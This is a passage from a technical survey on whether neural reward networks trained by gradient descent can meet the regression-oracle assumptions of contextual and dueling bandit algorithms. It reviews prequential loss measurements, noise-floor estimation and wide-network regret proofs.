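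The solver also needs to succeed only on the data that arise in a run. Assumption 2a covers every sequence of comparisons, but the derivation of MinMaxDB's bound uses the inequality only for the sequence that the run produces. Proofs that training is hard rely on specially constructed data, and real prompts and answers may be very different. Rohatgi and Foster say that deep-learning heuristics "could plausibly work well on natural data". Foster and colleagues make a similar argument about their own algorithm, RegCB. They prove that it can make about as many mistakes as the class has functions on a contrived problem, but on real datasets it matched or beat the alternatives in nearly all cases. They conclude that such problems don't come up in practice.

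But some algorithms, such as RegCB, produce unnatural data themselves. To find how high an action's reward could plausibly be, RegCB adds an invented example with a reward of 2 to a dataset whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1. It searches for the weight on this example at which the fit to the real data worsens by a set amount. Success on real data is weak evidence that a network would train well on this mixture. MinMaxDB and FALCON+ pass only real outcomes to the solver, so the argument applies better to them.

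Finally, most of the theorems need accurate predictions, not the exact minimiser. Rohatgi and Foster define oracles that may return any accurate predictor and have to succeed only on independent examples whose labels come from a function in the class plus noise. Finding the best member is NP-hard for many classes, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. Researchers think that predicting well by any available means is unlikely to be NP-hard, although it may be hard for other reasons. This argument doesn't cover greedy sampling, whose analysis assumes an exact maximum-likelihood fit.

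### Measurements on image classifiers

An online oracle must keep its cumulative loss low, and a developer can measure this loss for a real network by recording the loss on each example before training on it and adding up the results. Information theorists call the sum a prequential code length, because it is the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone training an identical copy of the network. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) splits this sum into the loss of any fixed setting of the weights on the same examples, plus the regret against that setting. Subtracting the loss of the best fixed setting in hindsight from the sum therefore leaves the prediction regret.

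The most systematic measurements are in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022), which compares ways of keeping this sum low on image datasets. Earlier work had used block-wise refitting, which cuts the sequence into blocks of increasing size. At each cut, it trains a new network to convergence on all the data so far and uses it to predict the next block. A variant that uses less compute continues training from the old weights.

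The alternative was online learning with replay. The learner predicts each small batch of new images as it arrives, trains on it, and then takes some training steps on old images. To save memory, it reads the old images from disk through several pointers. At step $t$, each pointer jumps back to the start of the data with probability $1/t$, so replay covers the past roughly evenly. This approach gave the lowest cumulative loss at most computing budgets, but on CIFAR-100, refitting from scratch did better when computation was plentiful.

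The table gives their totals in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, next to the best earlier results for similar networks.

| Dataset and network | Earlier total | 2022 total | 2022 average per image | Average when guessing uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 2,800 | 2,100 | 0.035 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-type network | 31,400 | 22,100 | 0.44 | 2.3 |
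| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.32 million | 2.21 million | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 tuned by hand | 3.32 million | 1.93 million | 1.5 | 6.9 |

All of these networks predict far better than chance, which supports the ansatz. But the totals don't show how far a solver is from the best possible result. The earlier ImageNet total was respectable when it appeared, yet the later hand-tuned run with the same architecture beat it by 1.39 million nats, more than one nat per image. Adjusting just one number, which scales the network's confidence, reduced the ImageNet total by 60,000 nats.

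Training in sequence also led to a higher test loss. The ResNet-50 with the 2.21 million total finished at 1.29, whereas conventional training on the full dataset reached 1.15. If that gap persisted, regret would grow by 0.14 nats with every new image, and an online oracle must avoid such linear growth. Bornschein and colleagues suspect the cause is a known weakness of networks that continue from old weights, which often generalise worse than networks trained from scratch on the same data. The gap is not inevitable, since the hand-tuned run reached 1.06 with almost five times as much computation.

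Two years later, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, moved to transformers and to data that change over time. Their system took 37 million photographs in chronological order, predicting where each was taken and then training on it. Its average accuracy was 70% with image features from a pretrained network and 67% when everything was trained from scratch, compared with about 38% and 37% for earlier methods. Much of this accuracy came from giving the transformer access to recent photographs and their labels, and a version without that access reached only 19%. The access helps because consecutive photographs often come from related places, so it would not help with randomly ordered comparisons.

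Recent work has concentrated on what to subtract from the cumulative loss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, subtract the final network's loss on the training data. They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between this difference and the gap between training and test loss. On CIFAR-100, however, the difference was negative for three of 99 networks. Those three had learned little, with final training accuracy below 25%. If the difference were used to measure regret, they would score best even though they were the worst solvers.

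Donoway and colleagues subtract the final network's test loss instead, once for each training example. They acknowledge that the resulting score is only a lower bound on the shortfall against the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown. The score can be far below the true shortfall. A network that forecasts 50% for every comparison throughout training has a constant loss, so it scores zero even if the true win probabilities are all 90%. Judging whether a solver can stand in for an oracle therefore requires a reference that doesn't come from the training run.

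### How to measure a reward network

No published study appears to report cumulative next-comparison loss for a reward network. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) came close in *WorldPM*, where they trained reward networks with up to 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using votes as labels. They used each pair only once, so the loss on each batch before the update was a next-comparison loss. It fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs, and dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million. Since the loss was still falling that late, the network had spent most of the run above the lowest achievable loss. Measuring the gap would require an estimate of the noise floor, the loss that remains even when the forecasts equal the true probabilities.

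A developer could make the full measurement as follows:

1. Put the comparisons in random order, or keep the order in which they arrived.
2. Before training on a batch, record the network's forecast and its loss on every comparison in the batch.
3. Train on the batch, with replay of old comparisons if desired.
4. Have several people label the same pairs independently, and use their disagreement to estimate the noise floor.
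5. Subtract the floor from the cumulative loss, and plot the excess against the number of comparisons.

Many developers train reward networks for a single pass anyway. The *Command A* report, for example, describes a collapse in performance on a second pass. For these developers, step 2 requires only saving numbers that the training program already computes.

Suppose ten people have voted on each of four pairs, and the vote shares are the true probabilities. The lowest possible expected cross-entropy loss for a pair with win probability $p$ is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$.

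| Votes for A | Forecast for A | Training label | Log loss | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.80 | A | 0.223 | 0.325 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.70 | B | 1.204 | 0.673 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.60 | A | 0.511 | 0.611 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.55 | A | 0.598 | 0.693 |
| Total | | | 2.536 | 2.302 |

The excess is 0.234 nats. Most of this is bad luck with the second label, since forecasts this accurate have an expected excess of only 0.086 nats. Luck contributes less to the average as the number of comparisons grows. The excess also connects to MinMaxDB's bound through Pinsker's inequality, which implies that a forecast's squared error is at most twice its expected excess log loss when a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1.

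Estimating the floor is harder than the example suggests. Vote shares from ten people look more decisive than the true probabilities, which lowers the estimated floor by about 0.05 nats per pair. Over 100,000 comparisons, this would add about 5,000 nats of apparent regret that the solver did not cause. Squared loss avoids this bias and requires only two labels per pair. If labels are coded as +1 and −1 and forecasts use the same scale, the floor is the average squared loss of perfect forecasts, which is twice the rate at which two annotators disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the floor is 0.60. A network with an average squared loss of 0.66 would then have a mean squared error of 0.06, or a typical error of 12 percentage points in the win probability.

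The guarantees require much smaller errors. In the earlier MinMaxDB example, a prediction regret of 1,000 over a million rounds allows an average squared error of about 0.001, or a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. Confirming an error that small would require a very precise estimate of the noise floor. With 10,000 doubly labelled pairs and 30% disagreement, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.009, nine times the allowed average squared error. Reducing it to 0.001 would require about 840,000 such pairs. A measurement of ordinary size could therefore show that a solver is poor, but not that it meets this requirement.

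Public datasets are much smaller than that. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets, each with about 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons and several annotations per comparison. More votes per pair also help, and an AI model can supply them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) collects ten votes from a teacher model for each of 1,000 test prompts, though the resulting floor reflects the teacher's inconsistency, not people's.

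The floor does not have to be estimated when the labels are simulated. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true reward and generated up to 300,000 comparisons from it. In their noisy experiments, they drew each label with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the floor can be computed exactly from the rewards. They then trained much smaller reward networks in a single pass. Each update used two complete groups of comparisons, each about one prompt. They studied the quality of the responses these networks select, but the same set-up would give the excess loss with little extra work. It would not show how well gradient descent does on labels from people.

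### Why accuracy figures cannot settle the question

Published evaluations of reward networks mostly report accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the network scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Command A* (2025) reports 92.7% for its reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, reasoning and safety. In *WildReward* (2026), two public models that score 90.2% and 94.3% on RewardBench predict only 61.0% and 63.6% of human choices on PPE, a test set with votes from users of the website Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues reach 65% to 69% on the same human choices with fine-tuned networks of 72 billion weights.

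Other tests of human preference give similar results. *DualEval* (2026) leaves out ties and finds that a proprietary reward model predicts the human winner in 74% of coding comparisons and 88% of mathematics comparisons. A public model does so in 57% and 71%. Each percentage is based on fewer than 200 comparisons. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of particular users' preferences, the best model's accuracy doesn't exceed 76% in any domain.

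Noisy labels can lower a network's accuracy even when gradient descent works well. In the noisy dataset of Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the labels contradict the true rewards, so even a network that learned these rewards perfectly would score only about 66% on such labels. To interpret an accuracy of 65% on human choices, we need to know how often people agree about the same pairs. If each annotator independently had a 75% chance of choosing the favourite in every pair, two annotators would agree 62.5% of the time, and no network could be expected to score above 75%.

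High accuracy also doesn't show that the oracle's guarantee holds, because accuracy ignores how confident the forecasts are. Suppose the first response wins with probability 0.6. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both correctly favour it, so both have an accuracy of 60%, but their expected excess log losses are 0.016 and 1.18 nats respectively. MinMaxDB uses the size of the forecasts to decide how often to try each action, so with the overconfident forecast it could almost stop trying a response that wins 40% of the time.

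*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) adjusts the probabilities of two public reward models, including the one that scores 94.3% on RewardBench, because they may be overconfident. It sorts the forecasts into 30 groups and replaces each forecast with the observed share of wins in its group. Some researchers now test calibration directly, checking, for example, whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does this for Bradley–Terry reward models from a public leaderboard, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports calibration error and squared loss for networks that choose their own comparisons.

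Calibration alone is also too weak a test. If the order of the two responses is random, a network that forecasts 50% for every comparison is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about what people prefer. This would show up in its excess log loss, which would keep growing by the same amount per comparison on average.

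## The view that gradient descent can be proved to qualify in special cases

A proof could show that a reward network's error is as small as the theorems require, which tests of ordinary size cannot confirm. Several research groups have proved that gradient descent, or a close variant, trains neural networks well under special conditions. Some of the proofs assume a network so wide that training barely changes its weights. Others assume that the true reward has a simple structure that training can find.

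### Why width makes the loss almost convex

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\phi(w_j \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is a smooth function, each $a_j$ stays fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts the weights $w_j$ from random starting values of order one. Suppose training has to raise the output on some input by 1. If every neuron's contribution shifts by $\delta$ in the useful direction, the output rises by $m \cdot \delta/\sqrt m = \sqrt m\,\delta$, so a shift of $1/\sqrt m$ is enough. That is 0.01 with 10,000 neurons and 0.0001 with 100 million.

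Because the weights move so little, the network stays nearly linear in them. The error in a linear approximation to a smooth function is proportional to the square of the move, here about $1/m$ per neuron. Summing these errors over $m$ neurons and dividing by $\sqrt m$ gives a total error of order $1/\sqrt m$, which is tiny compared with the change of 1 in the output. The slopes of the output with respect to the weights, computed at the start, therefore act as a fixed list of features, and training only learns their coefficients. This makes the network a linear reward model with a very long feature list, and it behaves like a fixed-kernel method.

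For a linear model the logistic and squared losses are convex. For a very wide network they are almost convex, meaning that any two settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ near the start satisfy

$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell(\theta') + \langle \nabla \ell(\theta'),\, \theta - \theta' \rangle - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the network widens. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is ordinary convexity. It does not contradict the earlier example in which two orderings of the same neurons computed $|z|$ and their midpoint did not. Reorderings of a wide network still exist, but to reach one, the neurons would have to move a distance of order one, and training moves each of them by only about $1/\sqrt m$.

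The region near the starting weights must also contain a good fit. To guarantee this, theorists use the neural tangent kernel matrix, a table of the inner products of the slopes for every pair of inputs. They assume that its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is positive, which means that no input's slopes are a linear combination of the others'. Small weight changes can then produce any outputs on the training inputs. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) shows that for $T$ inputs, a width of order $T^3/\lambda_0^4$ is enough, and that the weights as a whole move a distance of order $\sqrt T/\lambda_0$. With 1,000 inputs and $\lambda_0 = 1$, that width is a billion neurons per layer, ignoring constant factors. Two nearly identical prompts have nearly identical slopes, which pushes $\lambda_0$ towards zero, and halving $\lambda_0$ multiplies the width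 by 16.

### An online oracle from a wide network

Deb and colleagues use this regime to build an online regression oracle for SquareCB. The oracle uses projected online gradient descent, which takes one gradient step on each new example. If the weights leave a fixed ball around their starting values, the algorithm moves them back to the nearest point in the ball.

Earlier work on almost convex losses gave this solver a prediction regret of order $\sqrt T$, which SquareCB converts into a decision regret of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$. This is the same weak rate as for online gradient descent on linear functions. The regret of gradient descent is also proportional to the distance between the starting weights and the benchmark weights. If the benchmark is a network that fits $T$ arbitrary labels, that distance may be $\sqrt T/\lambda_0$, and the bound rises to order $T$. The $\sqrt T$ rate therefore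 requires rewards that the network can represent within a fixed distance of its starting weights.

Deb and colleagues aim for a regret of order $\log T$, using a condition called quadratic growth. A loss satisfies it with constant $\mu$ if

$$\ell(\theta) - \ell(\theta^*) \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimiser nearest to $\theta$. In other words, weights with a low loss must be close to a minimiser.

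To see how this helps, let $\bar\theta$ be the best fixed weights in hindsight and $\theta_t$ the solver's weights in round $t$. With a step size of $4/(\mu t)$, the usual analysis of gradient descent bounds the regret by the sum over rounds of $\frac{\mu}{8}\|\theta_t - \bar\theta\|^2$, plus terms proportional to $1/t$ that add up to order $\log T$. Suppose the loss in round $t$ has a single minimiser. If $\theta_t$ and $\bar\theta$ both have a low loss, both are close to that minimiser, and so they are close to each other:

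$$\|\theta_t - \bar\theta\|^2 \le \frac{4}{\mu}\big(\ell_t(\theta_t) + \ell_t(\bar\theta)\big).$$

The distance terms therefore add up to at most half of the two cumulative losses. Rearranging gives

$$\text{prediction regret} \;\le\; O\Big(\frac{G^2}{\mu}\log T\Big) + O(\varepsilon T) + 2\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\bar\theta),$$

where $G$ bounds the slope of the loss.

The argument fails if a round's loss has several minimisers, because $\theta_t$ could be near one and $\bar\theta$ near another. A neural network has a vast number of them, since many changes to its weights leave the output on a given example unchanged. Deb and colleagues respond by adding a small random perturbation to the output. They multiply each weight's displacement from its starting value by a random sign, add up the results, and scale the sum by $c/m^{1/4}$. Averaged over the signs, the squared loss becomes

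$$\tfrac12\,(y - f)^2 + \frac{c^2}{2\sqrt m}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2 .$$

The perturbation acts as a weak penalty on distance from the starting point, which selects a single minimiser. In practice, the algorithm averages over a number of random draws proportional to $\log m$.

With this device, Deb and colleagues state a prediction regret of order $\log T$ and a decision regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. A second algorithm, which uses a logarithmic loss, has a stated decision regret of order $\sqrt{KL^*} + K$, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best policy, so it does better when a nearly perfect policy exists. However, the analysis of the logarithmic loss requires every outcome to stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1, whereas the label of a comparison is always exactly 0 or 1.

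Two steps of the argument for $\log T$ are open to doubt, though the $\sqrt T$ rate depends on neither. Deb and colleagues treat the last term of the regret bound as negligible because a wide enough network can fit every label, an assumption that a later section examines for noisy labels. They also treat $\mu$ as independent of the width, which is hard to reconcile with a single minimiser. If the weights move in a direction that leaves the output on the current example unchanged, only the penalty grows, with curvature $c^2/\sqrt m$, so $\mu$ cannot be much larger than that. If $c$ is a constant, the term $(G^2/\mu)\log T$ therefore grows with $\sqrt m$, which far exceeds $T$ at the widths in question. Letting $c^2$ grow in proportion to $\sqrt m$ would keep $\mu$ constant, but the network could then no longer fit the labels without a large penalty.

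Deb and colleagues tested a simpler setting in their experiments, turning six classification datasets into bandit problems with a noiseless reward of 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. To make the data adversarial, they raised the share of the class with the lowest accuracy every 500 rounds. The network ran without the perturbation and had 100 hidden neurons, whereas a width of $T^3$ would be 125 million for the first 500 rounds alone. The version with logarithmic loss had lower cumulative regret than four existing neural bandit algorithms on all six datasets, averaged over 20 runs. In a separate comparison, adding the perturbation made little difference. These results suggest that small networks can serve SquareCB well on clean labels, but they do not test the theorem.

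### Effective dimension

Other analyses in the wide-network regime avoid the online oracle and bound decision regret directly. NeuralUCB, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, is optimistic. It adds a bonus to an action's predicted reward wherever the action's slopes differ from those of past choices. NeuralTS, from 2021, adds random noise of a similar size. The regret bounds of both are of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, where $\tilde d$ is the effective dimension

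$$\tilde d = \frac{\sum_i \log(1 + h_i/\lambda)}{\log(1 + TK/\lambda)}.$$

Here the $h_i$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix for all $TK$ context-action pairs, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on weight changes. A direction in feature space adds nearly 1 to $\tilde d$ if its eigenvalue is close to $TK$ and nearly 0 if its eigenvalue is far below $\lambda$. If the inputs vary in only five directions, $\tilde d$ is about 5, however many weights the network has.

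Deb and colleagues prove that both bounds can be linear in $T$, which makes them empty, since regret can never exceed a constant times $T$. Leaving out constants, the NeuralUCB bound is

$$\sqrt T\,\Big(D + S\sqrt{\lambda D}\Big), \qquad D = \sum_i \log(1 + h_i/\lambda),$$

where $S$ reflects how far the weights must move to represent the true reward. A larger $\lambda$ reduces $D$ but increases the second term. Deb and colleagues show that if the true reward has a component of at least constant size along every eigenvector, each of the $TK$ directions adds a fixed amount whatever the value of $\lambda$, and the bound is at least of order $\sqrt K\,T$. (Their printed example, a reward vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector, is impossible with more than two eigenvectors, but they remark that components of constant size suffice.) For NeuralTS, they show that the bound is at least of order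 $K\,T^{3/2}$ if $\lambda_0$ stays constant as the data grow.

The proof concerns the bounds and does not establish how much regret the algorithms incur. It does show that two assumptions conflict. A wide network can easily fit its data if $\lambda_0$ is large, but that requires inputs that differ in many directions, whereas a small effective dimension requires inputs that vary mostly in a few.

### Wide networks trained on comparisons

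*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to comparisons. After each round, the algorithm trains a network on all past comparisons, using the logistic loss for the Bradley–Terry model plus a penalty on distance from the starting weights. It then chooses two actions to compare. The first has the highest predicted reward. The second maximises the predicted reward plus a bonus for differing from the first in ways that past comparisons have not covered. A variant replaces the bonus with random sampling.

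In the wide-network regime, a matrix formula for this bonus replaces the nonconvex search that neural networks otherwise require. Let $z$ be the difference between the slopes for the two actions, divided by $\sqrt m$, and let $z_s$ be the same quantity for the comparison in round $s$. The theorem states that, with high probability, the error in the predicted reward difference is at most

$$\Big(\beta + B\sqrt{\lambda/\kappa} + 1\Big)\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z} \;+\; \text{a small error}, \qquad V = \frac{\lambda}{\kappa} I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top,$$

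with $\beta = \frac1\kappa\sqrt{\tilde d + 2\log(1/\delta)}$. The constant $B$ bounds the size of the true reward as the kernel measures it, and $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of $\sigma$ over the possible reward differences. The small error arises because the network is not exactly linear.

For rewards between −1 and 1, $\kappa$ is about 0.105. With an effective dimension of 100 and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is then about 98. If $z$ has length 1 and the learner has made $n$ comparisons with the same $z$, the square root is about $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing the term with $\beta$ to 0.1 would take nearly a million such comparisons.

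The regret is of order

$$\Big(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d}}{\kappa} + B\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}}\Big)\sqrt{T\,\tilde d},$$

which grows more slowly than $T$ if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Verma and colleagues define $\tilde d$ without the denominator and sum over all pairs of actions in each round, so they expect it to be larger than in ordinary neural bandits. Their definition runs into the same conflict. With $\lambda$ fixed, $\tilde d$ is at least $T(K-1)\log(1 + \kappa K\lambda_0/\lambda)$, so the guarantee is useful only if $\lambda_0$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt T$ as comparisons accumulate.

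*Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) reports a required network width $m$ of order $T^{14}$ for $T$ rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is $10^{42}$ neurons per layer, before constants. The exponent is so large because the error of the linear approximation shrinks only as $m^{-1/6}$. This error accumulates to $T^{7/3} m^{-1/6}$ in the proof, and keeping that below 1 requires $m \ge T^{14}$. The required width also grows with depth $L$, since one of the conditions contains the factor $L^{21}$, which is about 10 billion for three layers.

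The proof also assumes that training ends exactly where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent generally only approaches such a point, so the theorem still relies on an idealised solver. In the experiments, Verma and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, retrained them every 20 rounds with 50 gradient steps, and recomputed the slopes as the weights changed instead of keeping those from the starting weights. On synthetic quadratic and cosine rewards with five features, these networks had lower regret than linear methods, which cannot represent such rewards.

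Oh and colleagues reduce the width to order $T^6$, or $10^{18}$ for 1,000 rounds. They compute the bonus from the last layer only, and after each round of gradient steps they minimise the loss exactly over that layer's weights. With the other layers fixed, this is a logistic regression and therefore convex, so the exact solution can be computed. With numerical rewards, the last layer's solution has a formula that bounds the size of its weights, and a width of order $T^3$ suffices. With comparisons, the solution has no formula, so Oh and colleagues first prove a loose bound that grows with $\sqrt t$, then use the network's width to tighten it to a constant. They say that proving the constant bound directly would reduce the required width to order $T^3$.

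Their regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, where $d$ is the dimension of the features in the last layer. A second version, which gives more weight to comparisons with predictable outcomes, replaces $d\sqrt T$ with $\sqrt{dT} + d\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}$, where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label in round $t$. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between −1 and 1, this variance is never below 0.105, so the main term shrinks by at most a factor of three.

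| Analysis | Labels | Width required | For 1,000 examples | For 15 million examples | Width in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues (fitting step only) | Numerical | $T^3$ | $10^9$ | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | 100 |
| Oh and colleagues | Comparisons | $T^6$ | $10^{18}$ | $10^{43}$ | 100 to 1,000 |
| Verma and colleagues | Comparisons | $T^{14}$ | $10^{42}$ | $3 \times 10^{100}$ | 50 |

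The widths in the table omit constants, logarithms and the dependence on $\lambda_0$. They are sufficient but may be far larger than necessary, since a new analysis and a modified algorithm reduced the requirement from $T^{14}$ to $T^6$. Oh and colleagues found that average regret kept falling over 10,000 rounds with 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer. Their theorem cannot explain this result because, for that many rounds, it applies only to networks with at least about $10^{24}$ neurons.

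In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to labels that arrive late or never, as often happens with human annotators. Their loss corrects for missing labels by dividing each label that arrives in time by the probability that a label does so, which the learner must know. If 80% of labels arrive in time, each of those counts 1.25 times. They state a sublinear regret guarantee for neural networks under the same wide-network assumptions.

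### A reward that depends on one direction

In the wide-network regime, the network never learns new features, although many researchers regard feature learning as a main strength of neural networks. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the network does learn features. Each input $x$ represents a prompt and response together as $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The true reward is a single-index model, $r^*(x) = g(\theta^* \cdot x)$, where $\theta^*$ is a hidden direction and $g$ is a polynomial that is bounded above. The labels are scores rather than comparisons, and each equals $r^*(x)$ plus a bounded random error.

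Training a two-layer network of $N$ neurons then takes place in two stages:

1. Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the direction of each neuron, using a new example at every step and giving an example with score $y$ the weight $e^{y/\beta_1}$. The output weights stay fixed.
2. The directions stay fixed, each neuron receives a random offset, and a weighted ridge regression finds the output weights. This problem is convex and has an exact solution.

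The first stage is the nonconvex one. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an overlap of only about $1/\sqrt d$ with $\theta^*$, or 0.03 for $d = 1{,}000$, so gradient descent starts with a very weak signal. The signal's strength depends on how $g$ correlates with the Hermite polynomials, which begin $u,\; u^2-1,\; u^3-3u,\; u^4-6u^2+3$ and are uncorrelated with each other when $u$ is standard normal. The information exponent of $g$ is the degree of the lowest one that correlates with $g$. If the exponent is $k$, the signal is proportional to the overlap to the power $k-1$.

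For example, the reward $g(u) = -u^4+6u^2-3$ correlates only with the fourth Hermite polynomial, so its information exponent is 4 and the signal for $d = 1{,}000$ is about 0.00003. Its square correlates with $u^2-1$, which gives an exponent of 2. No transformation of $g$ can lower the exponent to 1, because $g$ is symmetric and no transformation of a symmetric function correlates with $u$. The generative exponent, which is the lowest exponent that any transformation of the reward can achieve, is therefore 2. The signal at that exponent is about 0.03, a thousand times stronger.

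The exponential weights provide such a transformation. Expanding $y\,e^{y/\beta_1}$ gives $y + y^2/\beta_1 + \dots$, which includes the square. If $\beta_1$ is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the useful term disappears. If it is very small, a few high scores dominate training. Higuchi and colleagues prove that any fixed $\beta_1$ above a threshold that does not depend on $d$ works. With high probability, a constant fraction of the neurons then reach a clear overlap with $\theta^*$ after a number of steps of order

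$$\beta_1^{2(I-1)}\; d^{\,\max(p-1,\,1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $p$ is the generative exponent and $I$ is the lowest power of $g$ that attains it. In the example, $p = I = 2$, so the time is of order $\beta_1^2 d$. With an exponent of 4, the factor $d$ would become $d^3$, a billion instead of 1,000. Bringing the overlap up to $1-\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\beta_1^{2(I-1)} d/\varepsilon^2$ steps. The proof tracks a simplified version of the gradient that keeps only its leading term early in training.

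Higuchi and colleagues then bound the value of the policy that developers would deploy. As in greedy sampling, this is the best policy for the learned reward under a KL penalty, and a temperature $\beta_2$ plays the role of $1/\eta$. The benchmark is the same kind of policy with the true reward and a temperature of $\beta^*$. If $g$ has ordinary rounded peaks, as in the example, and the second stage uses $n$ examples with weights $e^{y/\beta_2}$, the difference in expected true reward is at most of order

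$$|\beta^* - \beta_2| + \beta_2 + D\Big[\beta_2^{-7/4}\Big(\frac1N + \varepsilon\Big) + \beta_2^{-11/8}\,(\delta n)^{-1/4}\Big]$$

with probability $1-4\delta$. The factor $D$ measures how poorly the weighted examples cover the responses that the learned policy favours.

A low temperature pushes the policy harder towards high rewards but magnifies errors in the learned reward. Halving $\beta_2$ multiplies the term for imperfect features by 3.4 and the term for limited data by 2.6, not counting any change in $D$. Cutting the limited-data term by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many examples. Higuchi and colleagues also study weights computed from a preliminary reward network, which they consider closer to practice. The bound for that scheme can worsen much faster as $\beta_2$ falls, with $\beta_2^{-1-s/2}$ in place of $\beta_2^{-7/4}$, where $s$ is the number of dimensions that the neurons'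 directions and $\theta^*$ span together.

This result does not obviously extend to comparisons. The first stage relies on squares and higher powers of the score, but a comparison's label has only two values, and any function of a two-valued label is a linear function of it. Reweighting by the label therefore provides no new information. The curve $\sigma$ in the Bradley–Terry model might supply the missing nonlinearity, since a win probability is not a linear function of the rewards, but that would need a separate proof.

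### Low-degree polynomials

A single hidden direction is a strong restriction. Yang and Li (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials*, allow the target to be any polynomial of degree $k$ whose size, measured using the kernel, is within a fixed limit. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the labels are numerical and noisy. At each step, their algorithm computes the errors on the training data and discards the part outside the span of the kernel matrix's leading eigenvectors, which prevents the network from fitting noise in the other directions. It keeps on the order of $d^k$ eigenvectors, matching the order of the number of coefficients in such a polynomial.

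When the number of examples $n$ is at least of order $d^{2k}$, the squared error on fresh inputs is of order $d^k/n$. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The proof requires a width of order $(n/d^k)^{25/2}\, d^{5/2}$. For a quadratic in 100 dimensions with 100 million examples, that is $10^{55}$ neurons, ignoring constants. Yang and Li describe the projection as a form of feature learning, but it is closer to feature selection, because each neuron stays extremely close to its starting weights and the eigenvectors come from a kernel that is fixed in advance.

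Unlike the argument for $\log T$ regret, this proof handles noisy labels without requiring a perfect fit. It comes close to providing an offline regression oracle with a known error bound. If FALCON+ could use the result, its decision regret would be of order $\sqrt{K d^k T}$. However, FALCON+ needs predictions that are accurate under its current rule for choosing actions. As it learns, it concentrates on promising actions, so the inputs are no longer uniform on the sphere.

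### How far real reward models are from these conditions

These proofs all limit how much of the training problem is nonconvex. In the wide-network regime, training stays in a region where the loss is almost convex. In the single-index model, gradient descent only has to find one direction, and the problem is convex after that. So nonconvexity alone does not rule out a guarantee.

Reward models in use violate the conditions. The largest networks in *WorldPM* trained on 15 million comparisons and had 72 billion weights, but even the $T^3$ requirement would call for far more than 72 billion neurons in a single layer. The proofs assume Gaussian or uniform inputs, or a kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is safely above zero, whereas prompts and responses are text, often close variants of one another. The analyses that use comparisons as labels assume that training reaches an exact stationary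 point or fits the last layer exactly, but developers usually stop after one pass over the data.

The proofs also assume that training starts from random weights, and they use this randomness to calculate the kernel, whereas reward models start as pretrained language models. Pretraining could help, because it may supply features that let training change the weights only slightly. A proof would then need assumptions about the pretrained network in place of the theory of random weights.

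The guarantees are also hard to use as inputs to MinMaxDB or FALCON+, because these algorithms need a specific number and an expression such as $O(\log T)$ leaves the constants unspecified. A developer could measure some of the missing quantities by computing the slopes of a pretrained reward network on several thousand comparisons, building the kernel matrix, and checking how $\lambda_0$ and the effective dimension change as the sample grows.

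## The view that no efficient training method can qualify for general networks

The proofs in the previous section restrict either the true reward or how far the weights move during training. Complexity theory suggests that some such restriction is unavoidable, because even a modest neural network can compute functions that no known efficient method can learn from examples. A method is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

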